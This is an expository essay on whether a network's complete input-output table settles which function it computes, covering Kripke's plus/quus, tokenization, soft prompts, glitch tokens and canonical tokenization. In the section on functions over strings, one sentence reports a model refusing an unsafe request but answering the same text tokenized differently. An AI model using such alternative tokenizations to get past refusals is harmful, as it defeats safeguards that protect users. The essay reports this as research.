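# Does a complete input-output table settle which function a neural network computes?

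## The complete table and the argument that it settles the function

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another using a long list of values, called weights, which training adjusts. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each unit of text that might come next. Suppose training is over and the weights stay fixed. The text is made of units from a finite set, and the network takes only a limited number of them at once, so it has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, someone could list every possible input with its output, and this list is the network's complete table.

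In set theory, a function is a set of pairs that matches each input with one output, whatever rule or procedure produces the pairs. The complete table is itself such a set, so it seems to settle which function the network computes. The doubt comes from the philosophy of language. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke set out a sceptical argument that nothing about a person's past sums makes it true that she was adding, rather than computing another function that gives the same results for those sums. His example depends on sums that she has never done, whereas a complete table includes every input.

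### Tokens, window and weights

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) defines a vocabulary as a finite set whose members are called tokens. Tokens could be letters or whole words, but in practice they are mostly pieces of words, such as "ing" or "pre", along with common short words and single characters. Each token has a number, its token ID, and a program called a tokenizer turns a text into a sequence of these numbers. Designers also add a few special tokens that don't represent any text, for instance to mark where a text begins and ends.

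The context window is the largest number of tokens that the network can take as input at once. In some networks, this limit is built into the weights. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs some way to represent word order, and one common method is to learn a separate list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Phuong and Hutter point out that this method requires a fixed maximum length, because the number of lists must be finite and set before training.

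The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Separate code then picks one token, often at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. So each row of the complete table pairs a sequence of tokens with the full list of probabilities. Any setting that alters the probabilities, such as the "temperature" that makes them more or less even, must be the same in every row.

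Counting the rows is simple. With V tokens there are V sequences of length one, V² of length two, and so on up to Vⁿ for a window of n tokens:

V + V² + … + Vⁿ = V(Vⁿ − 1)/(V − 1).

(This leaves out the empty sequence, which would add one row.) Take a network with three tokens, a, b and c, and a window of two. It has 3 + 9 = 12 possible inputs. To keep the entries short, let the output be only the most probable next token. A complete table for such a network might look like this:

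| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| b | b |
| c | c |
| a a | a |
| a b | b |
| a c | c |
| b a | b |
| b b | c |
| b c | a |
| c a | c |
| c b | a |
| c c | b |

If we read a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, the last nine rows give the sum of the two numbers modulo 3, meaning that 3 counts as 0 and 4 as 1.

The complete table for a real language model is too large for anyone ever to write out, so whether it settles the function is a question of principle. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024. Its complete table has about 10^4,814 rows, since 1,024 × log₁₀ 50,257 is about 4,814. Nearly all of the rows are for full-length inputs, and shorter inputs add about one part in 50,000. Most rows hold gibberish, because the table includes every sequence of tokens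 and not just those that someone might type.

The table still has definite contents, because the weights and the code are enough to produce any row. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the number of rows in its table. The table does not determine the weights, however. If an engineer reorders the units inside one layer of a network and moves their weights along with them, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same, apart from rounding. Many different networks therefore share one table, which leaves out some facts about their weights.

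### The table as a Markov chain

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same picture. A Markov chain moves from one state to another, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Here the states are all the token sequences that fit in the context window. Each step adds a token and, if the window is full, drops the first one.

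The example with three tokens has twelve states. From "a" the chain can move to "a a", "a b" or "a c". From "a b", which already fills the window, it can move to "b a", "b b" or "b c". If we restore the full probabilities in place of the single most probable token, all this fits in a 12-by-12 grid, where each cell gives the probability of moving from one state to another. Only three cells in each row are non-zero, or 36 out of 144. This matches the general formula Zekri and colleagues prove for the share of non-zero cells, (V − 1)/(Vⁿ − 1), which here is 2/8.

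The only part of the chain missing from the complete table is the rule about dropping the first token, which belongs to the program that calls the network. Given that rule, the rest can be calculated from the table without looking at the weights. For example, Zekri and colleagues show that once the window is full, the chain never goes back to a shorter sequence, and that in the long run the probabilities of the various full-length sequences settle to the same values whatever the prompt was. *Transformers as Markov processes*, a walk-through on a site of the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, notes that the states could instead be single tokens, but the next state would then depend on many earlier states and not just the last.

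Zekri and colleagues produced a complete table for a very small network. They used two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They generated a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is odd or even, and trained a small GPT-like model on it. They then prompted the model with every possible input and recorded the output probabilities. For a model the size of GPT-3, they estimated that the table would have about 10^9,632 non-zero cells, compared with about 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

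### Plus and quus

Kripke's example concerns a person who has so far never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5. The sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic: 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. His claim concerns what she meant by "plus" and "+" all this time. Perhaps she meant another function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

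x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus and wants to keep using the word as before, she should say 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But he argues that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and that fact is surprisingly hard to identify. Her past answers do not help. She may reply that she was following an instruction to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she did not mean "quount", an equally strange operation that agrees with counting for small heaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten kinds of fact the sceptic considers and rejects, including mental images, the simplicity of the addition hypothesis and the workings of a calculating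 machine.

The number 57 is only an illustration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) observes that people are finite and the series of numbers is infinite, so there will always be some number larger than any a given person has dealt with. The sceptic starts with what "plus" meant yesterday, because he could not state his own doubt if he began by doubting what words mean now. He then extends the conclusion to today.

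### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

This story can be read in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about machines. On the first, we lack evidence. Someone who has tested a pocket calculator only on numbers below 57 cannot tell from the results whether it computes plus or quus. There may well be a fact of the matter, and one more test would reveal it. This is called underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits more than one function.

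Kripke's sceptic makes a stronger claim. He says that even a speaker with a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour would find nothing that makes it true that she meant plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is usually interpreted as being about what facts there are, not what people can know, though some philosophers disagree. If the sceptic is right, this is a case of indeterminacy, meaning there is no fact about which function she meant.

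The philosopher W. V. Quine emphasized this contrast. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, a paper on his views, explains it using two accounts that contradict each other but fit all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if something in the world makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if nothing does. Quine thought that the choice between rival theories in natural science was merely underdetermined, while the choice between rival translations of a language was indeterminate. In his well-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one.

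Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation was just the ordinary gap between a theory and its evidence, which nobody takes as a reason to deny that there are facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that, on Quine's view, once we have settled on a theory of the physical world, that theory fixes what the facts are, and two incompatible translations can still both agree with all of them. Whether or not Quine was right about translation, the exchange shows that anyone claiming indeterminacy has to establish both that the evidence fails to separate two accounts and that no further fact separates them. For a neural network, the further facts would include its weights and its code.

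### What disappears when every row is there

Recent work on language models uses the plus and quus example in its usual form. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, substitute a model's training data for the speaker's past sums, and argue that success on any finite set of tests does not show that the model has acquired the rule for further cases. In their experiment on addition, models were almost always right for numbers no longer than those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which deals with functions on lists, concludes from plus and quus that any function that fits the observed examples can count as a valid extension of them.

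Both papers are about inputs that nobody has tried yet. The collapse that Barman and colleagues found is a simple case of underdetermination, because running the longer sums gave an answer. Had they tested every possible input, there would have been no untried sums on which a function like quus could differ from addition.

The toy table has twelve inputs and three possible output tokens, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible functions. Each row an observer sees divides the number of remaining functions by three. After nine rows, 27 functions are left. After eleven, there are three, which differ only on the missing input, and the twelfth row leaves one.

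The small model that Zekri and colleagues trained illustrates the same point with actual training data. Suppose that in their sequence 0 follows an even sum and 1 follows an odd one. Starting from 001, the next triples are 011, 110 and 100, and then 001 again. No starting point gives a longer cycle, so the training sequence can have contained at most four of the eight possible triples. The model's complete table also gives its outputs for the other triples, which the training data did not determine.

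The table also differs from the speaker's history because her past sums are things she did, whereas each row gives what the network would output if someone entered that input, whether or not anyone ever has. In this respect the table resembles one of the candidates that Kripke's sceptic rejects, the speaker's dispositions, or the answers she would give if asked. One of his objections is that dispositions are finite too, and so fall short of addition, which covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. Whether that objection applies to networks depends on whether the function we ascribe to a network also covers more than its inputs.

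### The argument for closure

The argument that a complete table settles which function a network computes uses the idea of a rival. A rival is a function that fits every row of the table but differs from another function that also fits every row.

1. The set of inputs that the network can accept is finite and definite.
2. For each of these inputs there is exactly one output.
3. The function that we ascribe to the network has those inputs, and no others, as its domain.
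4. There is a settled answer to what the entries in the table stand for.
5. Functions that agree on every input are identical.

Therefore no rival remains.

The argument is valid. Any two functions that fit every row have the same domain, the set of inputs in the table (premise 3). Each input has one row with one output (premises 1 and 2), and that row can be read in only one way (premise 4), so the two functions have the same value at every input. They are therefore the same function (premise 5).

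The proof needs only a definite set of inputs, so the word "finite" in premise 1 is unnecessary to it. An infinite list with an entry for every pair of whole numbers would separate plus from quus just as well. Finiteness still matters because it makes a complete list possible, and there can be no such list for a speaker who adds whole numbers.

The argument also depends on its definition of a rival, which excludes any function that conflicts with even one row. People often say that a calculator adds even though it gets certain sums wrong, meaning that addition is the standard for judging it. The argument doesn't address this usage. Zekri and colleagues separate what a model computes from the standard for judging it. They put the model's probabilities in one grid and the true probabilities of the language in another. A model is good to the extent that its grid is close to the true one, which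 can't be worked out from the model's grid alone.

Since the argument is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 5 is true by definition if a function is a set of pairs. But some people who ask what a network computes also want to know how it produces those pairs. One network might produce the toy table from twelve stored answers, and another by carrying out the steps of addition modulo 3. If "function" means the procedure, these networks compute different functions. Examining the weights might show which procedure each network uses, but the table can't, because it is the same for both.

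The toy table also shows how someone might question premise 4. Its entries are the letters a, b and c, which give addition modulo 3 if we read them as 0, 1 and 2 in that order. If we read a as 1, b as 2 and c as 0, the same rows give a different operation. The table doesn't include a rule for reading the letters, so if there is a settled reading, something other than the table has to settle it.

A variant of quus could be used to challenge premise 3. Addition has no largest number, so someone who says that a network adds may mean a function with inputs beyond the table's last row. Many functions match the whole table but differ on inputs beyond it. Kripke similarly redefines quus so that it differs from plus only beyond every sum that the speaker has any disposition to do. A defender of the argument can answer that the network does not compute any function defined on more inputs than the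 network can take. This answer may be correct, but it needs its own defence because ordinary descriptions of calculators and computers conflict with it.

Whether premise 2 is true depends largely on what counts as the output. If the output is the token that the code picks at random, the premise is false, because the same input can give different tokens on different runs. If it is the list of probabilities, the random pick doesn't affect it, but there may still be small numerical differences between runs.

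Premise 1 may not be the safest of the five, even though the vocabulary and the window are stated as numbers in the model's description, because the count of 10^4,814 rows assumed that an input is a sequence of tokens. Users type text, and the same text can correspond to several sequences. A vocabulary of the kind that Phuong and Hutter describe contains the word "is" as a single token and also the letters "i" and "s" as separate tokens, so the word has two spellings and two rows. A table with one row for each piece of text would be shorter, but whoever made it would first have to decide which of the two outputs to enter for "is".

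## What counts as an input: vectors, tokens and text

Before the network runs, the tokenizer turns the user's text into token IDs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, according to *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). This method starts with the smallest units, such as single characters or bytes, and merges neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules until no rule applies. For example, "i" and "s" might merge into "is".

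The network first replaces each ID with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The weights include one vector for each ID, so this step is only a lookup. All later steps are arithmetic on the vectors.

We could therefore say that the input enters at either of two places. If it enters before the lookup, an input is a sequence of token IDs. These are whole numbers in a fixed range, and the lookup gives no result for anything else, since there is no row 318.5. If it enters after the lookup, an input is a sequence of vectors. The later steps multiply and add, which works equally well for vectors that aren't in the lookup table. Text can't enter at either place, because the network can't look up or multiply letters until the tokenizer has turned them into numbers.

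Some researchers treat a language model's inputs as tokens, and others treat them as vectors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a language model as taking sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. The definition sets no limit on length, so this model has infinitely many inputs, unlike a network with a context window. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), Marro, Evangelista and colleagues start from vectors. They point out that the vectors for tokens form a finite set within a continuous space, and study what models do with the rest of the space.

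### Functions that agree on every token

Let the vectors for the same three tokens, a, b and c, be the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Suppose one network maps the number x to x, and another maps it to x + sin(πx). The two networks agree on all three tokens because the sine of any whole multiple of π is zero.

| Number entered | x | x + sin(πx) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (token a) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
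| 1 (token b) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (token c) | 2 | 2 |

A table with rows only for a, b and c can't separate these functions or rule out x + k sin(πx) for any other number k.

The trick doesn't depend on sines or on vectors with only one number. Let v₁, v₂, …, v_V be the vectors for the V tokens, and let f be any function that turns a vector into a number. Now add to f(x) the term

k · |x − v₁|² · |x − v₂|² · … · |x − v_V|²,

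where |x − v₁| is the distance between x and v₁. The product is zero when x is the vector of a token and positive everywhere else. So if k isn't zero, the new function agrees with f on every token and disagrees with it at every other point.

The network's weights and code determine which of these functions on vectors it computes, even though the token table doesn't. If k is one of the weights, an engineer can read it, or she can run the network on 0.5 and look at the output.

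In principle, a larger table with vectors as inputs could also settle which function the network computes. Computers store each number in a limited number of bits, so there are finitely many possible vectors. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values, or about 10^19,728. Someone who listed the output for every sequence of such vectors could repeat the argument for closure.

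### Soft prompts

Engineers do enter vectors that match no token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant did this with Google's language model T5 in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). They put a short series of vectors, called a soft prompt, before the vectors for the user's text, where an ordinary text prompt would go. Using examples with known answers, they adjusted the numbers in the soft prompt to make those answers more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

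On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, the largest T5 model did as well with soft prompts as it did when researchers retrained all 11 billion of its weights. A soft prompt of five vectors for this model contains only 20,480 numbers.

To see whether the vectors resembled words, Lester and colleagues looked for the tokens closest to each one. The nearest five were often closely related, such as "technology", "Technologies" and "technological". Random vectors didn't have such neighbours. But the nearest tokens, read in order, mostly made no sense as an instruction. Researchers are still refining soft prompt tuning, for example in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026).

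The token table doesn't determine what a network will do with a soft prompt. Two networks with the same token table could respond to it differently, just as x and x + sin(πx) agree at every integer but differ at 0.5.

A soft prompt can be described as giving the old function a new input or as creating a new function, and both descriptions fit the same program and the same numbers. Lester and colleagues use both. In comparing their method with others, they write that it works by "leaving the function fixed and adding new input representations", which implies that the function takes vectors. Elsewhere they suggest thinking of the soft prompt as a fixed series of special tokens whose vectors can change. On that description, the engineer has added tokens to the vocabulary and rows to the weights, so she has a new network with a new token table.

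Marro and colleagues tested vectors between two tokens. In the question "Are apples red?", they replaced the vector for "apples" with points on the straight line from "apples" to "bananas", without changing the weights. The answer from Meta's Llama 3 moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". When asked for the most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models predicted "green" partway along the line. Marro and colleagues conclude that models give these in-between vectors a meaning of their own. The evidence for this seems modest, since apples and bananas can both be green and continuous arithmetic tends to produce gradual changes. But it does show that the outputs between tokens can be orderly.

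In another experiment, they gave each token a "duration". They changed the formula for attention, the step in which the network combines information from different tokens, so that a token with a shorter duration counts for less. When they varied the duration of four "apple" tokens and asked for the number of fruits, Llama 3's answers ranged from 1 to 4. The new formula gives the same results as the old one if every duration is 1. But the original code doesn't take durations as input, so Llama 3's weights and code don't settle what it computes for half a token. Another researcher could extend the formula differently and still match the original on every sequence of vectors.

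### Tokens that text never produces

Even the token table has rows that no one can reach by typing. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the vocabularies of many models for "unreachable" tokens. They counted a token as unreachable if turning it into text and tokenizing that text gave a different ID. In Cohere's Command R, they found over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, which Cohere had added by hand.

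Other vocabulary entries have no text. Many vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses the eleven highest values. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but its vocabulary has 50,400 entries, 143 more than the tokenizer uses.

The 1,400 emoji tokens make up about 0.5% of Command R's 255,029 tokens, but they affect most of the table because more than 99% of all possible 1,000-token sequences contain at least one of them. A sequence may also be unreachable even if every token in it is reachable, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways.

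### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some tokens are easy to type but almost absent from the training data. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the network on another. A username that is common in the first collection gets its own token, even if it hardly ever appears in the second. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J. People often call these "glitch tokens" because they can produce strange output. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces the first systematic account of them to Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins in 2023.

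Land and Bartolo used tokens' vectors to find ones that might be under-trained. Some training methods shrink unused weights a little at each step, so the vector of a token that never appears ends up close to zero. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that would normally make a model repeat a token. If the model never gave the token a probability of 1% or more, they counted it as under-trained. In most models, they counted between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

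Newer models have such tokens too. The tokenizer for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, according to its model card, *gpt-oss*. The LessWrong post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that about 936 of them have very short vectors and so probably never occurred in training. Most of these are special tokens OpenAI reserved for later use.

Tang and colleagues asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat each token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task for 12% to 20% of tokens, and failed at repetition for 7% to 10%. These rates are much higher than those of Land and Bartolo, but the test was also much easier to fail. In one example, a model described an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when it contained the single token "fortawesome".

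These tokens belong in the table even though the network never learned what to do with them, because each one has a vector and the arithmetic gives a definite output for it. A bad output for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is still what the network computes. *MUTANT* (2025) provides an extreme case, with dummy tokens added on purpose that never occurred in the training data but had vectors like any others. If we removed every row that training had hardly influenced, we would also lose most of the rows made of ordinary words, since training covers only a tiny part of the table.

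### Three rules for the boundary

There are at least three ways to decide which inputs belong in the table. We could include whatever the arithmetic accepts, whatever the interface lets people enter, or whatever the designers meant to allow. Several of the cases above count as inputs under some of these rules but not others.

| Possible input | Arithmetic on vectors | Interface that takes only text | Designers' intentions |
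|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| An unreachable emoji token in Command R | Yes | No | Probably yes |
| A soft prompt for T5 | Yes | No | Unclear |

An advantage of the arithmetic rule is that the answer depends only on the weights and code, not on how anyone uses the network. But we still have to choose where the arithmetic starts. Starting at token IDs excludes soft prompts, while starting at vectors makes the token table incomplete. We could also start later. Lester and colleagues discuss a related method, prefix tuning, in which engineers insert trained vectors at every layer of the network. If those vectors count as inputs, even a complete table for the first layer's vectors leaves out some rows.

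The interface rule fits how most people use a chatbot. It excludes tokens that the tokenizer never produces and special tokens that the service filters out of users' messages. But it makes the function depend on software outside the network. The tokenizer for Google's Gemma models at first split HTML tags into pieces, so the special tokens for those tags were unreachable. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. Under the interface rule, a fix like this enlarges the network's domain and so changes its function, even if no weight changes. Two companies that run the same weights with different filters would also be running different functions.

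The designers' intentions can explain some tokens that look odd. OpenAI added tokens to gpt-oss specifically for its chat format, so they are intended inputs even if a service stops users from typing them. But designers may have had no intention about most inputs in the table, because they choose a procedure for building the vocabulary and don't approve each entry. Land and Bartolo traced the token "BjKPZFq" in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to a single document of encoded data. It's hard to say whether anyone meant the model to accept that token, let alone a thousand copies of it in a row. An input the designers didn't plan for can still have an output, so their intentions matter more for judging whether an output is an error than for deciding what counts as an input.

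Premise 1 of the argument for closure requires a finite and definite set of inputs. The arithmetic rule supplies one once we say where the input enters, but the designers' intentions don't. The count of 10^4,814 rows for GPT-2 treats token IDs as the inputs, and with that choice the premise is true. Someone who treats vectors as the inputs has a function with a different domain, so it isn't a rival in the argument's sense. She can accept that the table settles the function on tokens and still need the weights to find out the rest of her function. The interface rule can also give a finite set if the service limits message length, but its inputs are pieces of text, and the network's table has no rows for those.

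## Whether a language model computes a function over strings

A language model's complete table has rows only for token sequences. Chatbot users type and read text, so it is natural to say that the model computes a function over strings, meaning sequences of characters. Getting from the table to strings takes two more functions, both of which come with the tokenizer. The encoder turns a string into a sequence of tokens, and the decoder turns a sequence of tokens back into a string, usually by joining their texts in order.

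### Encoder and decoder

Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, define a tokenizer as a pair of this kind. They call it exact if encoding a string and decoding the result always returns the string:

decode(encode(s)) = s, for every string s.

Some tokenizers in use are not exact. If an encoder lowercases text and strips accents, "Café" and "cafe" give the same tokens, and no decoder can recover the difference. An encoder that replaces every unfamiliar character with one "unknown" token also loses information. We can set these cases aside, because exact tokenizers also cause difficulties.

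Exactness doesn't guarantee that decoding a token sequence and encoding the result returns the same sequence. Suppose a tokenizer has the vocabulary a, b, aa, ab and two merge rules: first join a and a into aa, then join a and b into ab. To encode "aab", it starts with a/a/b, where the slash separates tokens. The first rule turns this into aa/b, and the second no longer applies because b now follows aa. So aa/b is the canonical tokenization of "aab", the one sequence that the encoder produces for it. But a/ab and a/a/b also decode to "aab", and encoding that string again gives aa/b.

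A sequence t is therefore canonical exactly when encode(decode(t)) = t. In GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, the canonical tokenization of "Thing" is T/hing, although "Th" and "ing" are both tokens (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025).

If every token contains at least one character, a string of n characters has at most n tokens, so it has finitely many spellings, though the number can be very large. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) report in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* that "Hello, world" has 78 spellings in GPT-2's vocabulary. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, has more than 10^267 in Llama 2's vocabulary.

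### The condition for a function over strings

Write f(t) for the output that the table gives for the token sequence t. The obvious way to extend f to strings is to say that the output for a string is the output for any sequence that spells it. This works only if the spellings agree. In other words, the network induces a function on strings without further choices only if, for all token sequences t and u in the table,

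decode(t) = decode(u) implies that f(t) and f(u) are equivalent.

An operation on numbers written as fractions has to meet the same kind of condition. The fractions 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and doubling either gives 1. Adding the numerator and denominator gives 3 for 1/2 but 6 for 2/4, so it is an operation on written fractions, not on numbers.

The outputs only have to be equivalent, not identical, because different tokens can spell the same text. Suppose that after aa/b the network always gives the single token ab, and after a/ab it always gives a and then b. The next-token probabilities differ, but the text that follows is "ab" in both cases. We can count two outputs as equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities for every text that might follow.

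The condition applies only to spellings that fit in the context window, because the table has no rows for longer ones. With a window of two tokens, aa/b fits but a/a/b doesn't, so their outputs can't be compared.

A transformer's design does not guarantee that different tokenizations of the same string produce the same output. They give the network different vectors, and training on canonical tokenizations alone does little to make the outputs match. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, cite earlier work in which a model refused an unsafe request in its canonical tokenization but answered a different tokenization of the same text. One such pair is enough to violate the condition. Defining a function over strings then requires choosing one of the table rows for each string or a way to combine them.

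### Three candidates

The choice is easiest to see with whole texts. Let p(t) be the probability that the model, given no prompt, generates exactly the token sequence t and then stops. We get p(t) by multiplying entries from several rows. For aa/b, it is the probability of aa at the start, times the probability of b after aa, times the probability of stopping after aa/b. Suppose the model always stops before its window is full, so that p(t) sums to one over all token sequences.

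There are at least three ways to assign a probability to a string s:

- The canonical probability is p(encode(s)).
- The total probability is the sum of p(t) over every t with decode(t) = s.
- The renormalised probability is p(encode(s)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(t) over every canonical t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the string "aab" has three tokenizations: aa/b with probability 0.20, a/ab with 0.03 and a/a/b with 0.01. The first is canonical, and all canonical sequences together have probability 0.80. The canonical probability of "aab" is then 0.20, its total probability is 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.24, and its renormalised probability is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. For a second string, "ab", suppose the canonical tokenization has probability 0.22 and the spelling a/b has probability 0.01.

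| String | Canonical | Total | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.275 |

The candidates disagree even about which string is more probable. By total probability it is "aab", and by the other two it is "ab".

The canonical probabilities of all strings sum to 0.80 here because each string has only one canonical tokenization, and the sum leaves out the probability the model gives to non-canonical sequences. In an ordinary language model, some probability is always left out this way. The network's last step, softmax, turns scores into probabilities greater than zero, so every non-canonical sequence gets a little. Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers still routinely use the canonical probability in both training and evaluation.

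The total probability is arguably the right one for generated text. The total probability of "aab" is how often the text "aab" comes out when a program samples tokens from the model and decodes them. In 2024 Vieira and colleagues defined the string-level model this way, and noted that the formula doesn't include the encoder. However, the total is hard to calculate. Geh and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. They found that the canonical probability is a close substitute for most strings. Exceptions include "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical tokenization had only 0.0004 of the string's total probability.

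Gastaldi and colleagues show that as a series of models approaches the true probabilities of encoded text, its decoded output approaches the true probabilities of the text itself if and only if encoding and then decoding leaves those true probabilities unchanged. Every exact tokenizer meets this requirement. In the limit, non-canonical sequences have zero probability, because encoded text never contains them, and the three candidates are the same function. An actual network does not reach the limit, so for it they are three different functions.

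The complete table, the encoder and the decoder are enough, in principle, to calculate all three. Someone who asks for the probability of "aab" therefore needs no more evidence, but she has to say which of the three she means. This differs from the disagreement over whether a calculator computes plus or quus, where a further test would help.

### Forcing the model to write canonically

The three candidates also coincide if the model can't generate non-canonical sequences. Vieira and colleagues' 2025 paper describes several ways to prevent such sequences. The simplest is to let the model write a whole text, check whether its tokens are canonical, and start again if they aren't. The accepted texts follow the renormalised probability exactly, but the average number of attempts is 1/Z, which can be large.

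A cheaper method checks each token before the model writes it. The program gives probability zero to every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and scales up the others so that they again sum to one. The check is fast for byte-pair encoding, because a sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is. (This holds for the merge rules themselves. Many tokenizers first cut the text into chunks, for instance at spaces, which creates a few exceptions.)

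Masking tokens one at a time changes the relative probabilities of canonical texts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts with the token "aa" half the time and the token "a" the other half. After "aa", it always writes "b" and stops. After "a", it stops half the time and otherwise writes "ab" and stops.

| Sequence | Original model | Discard and retry | Mask each token |
|---|---|---|---|
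| aa/b | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| a/ab | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the original model, aa/b is twice as probable as a, and discarding bad texts preserves this ratio. Masking makes the two equally probable, because every text that would have become a/ab now ends after a. Vieira and colleagues correct for this by weighting each text generated with masking by the product of the shares of probability that the mask kept at each step. Here the weight is 1 for aa/b and 0.5 for a, which restores the two-to-one ratio. The average weight, 0.75, equals Z.

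Their last method builds the mask into the network's output layer and trains the weights further, which produces a new network with a new input-output table. They reason that the old weights were partly used to avoid non-canonical tokens, and that with the mask in place they can be used for something else.

The researchers tested the methods on three GPT-2 models and three Llama models, using held-out text from news articles and Wikipedia. Renormalising saved the 8-billion-weight Llama model 1.4 bits per text on both collections. The saving equals −log₂ Z, so this model's canonical probabilities sum to about 0.4 over all strings. Masking did better than renormalising for five of the six models on the Wikipedia text and for none on the news text.

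These gains are in predicting the tokens of encoded text. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that the probabilities of the decoded strings need not improve. In the small example, the original model writes "aab" with a total probability of 0.75. If "aab" also has a probability of 0.75 in real text, the original model already gives the string its correct probability, and both methods make the model less accurate.

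Enforcing canonical tokenisation with a mask changes the program's outputs, so it doesn't show that the original network computed the renormalised function. Even in the masked program, the network's input-output table still has rows for non-canonical inputs, and someone can reach them by entering token IDs directly.

### Saving the text and encoding it again

Suppose a model without a mask generates a and then ab, so the screen shows "aab". If the program keeps the token IDs, it gets the next output from the row for a/ab. If it saves only the text and encodes it again later, it gets aa/b and uses a different row. Suppose the probability that the next token is b is 0.1 in the first row and 0.6 in the second (invented numbers). A user who sees only "aab" can't tell which probability applies, because the table has exactly one output for each token sequence but the text doesn't determine the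 token sequence.

This happens in ordinary software. *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025), from Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research project for training AI agents, explains that chat interfaces have traditionally returned only strings. A model may generate "HAVING" as the tokens H and AVING, and the encoder may later split the same word into HAV and ING. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can also return the token IDs, so other programs can store those instead. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* also explains that several token sequences can decode to one string.

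Special tokens can also cause this problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) examines models that carry out tasks over many turns. The software decodes each turn into text and encodes it again when the conversation continues. Sometimes a model generates a control token, which marks the structure of the conversation, in the wrong place. The decoder writes out the token's name, and the encoder then treats that name as ordinary text, so several ordinary tokens replace one special token even though the string is the same.

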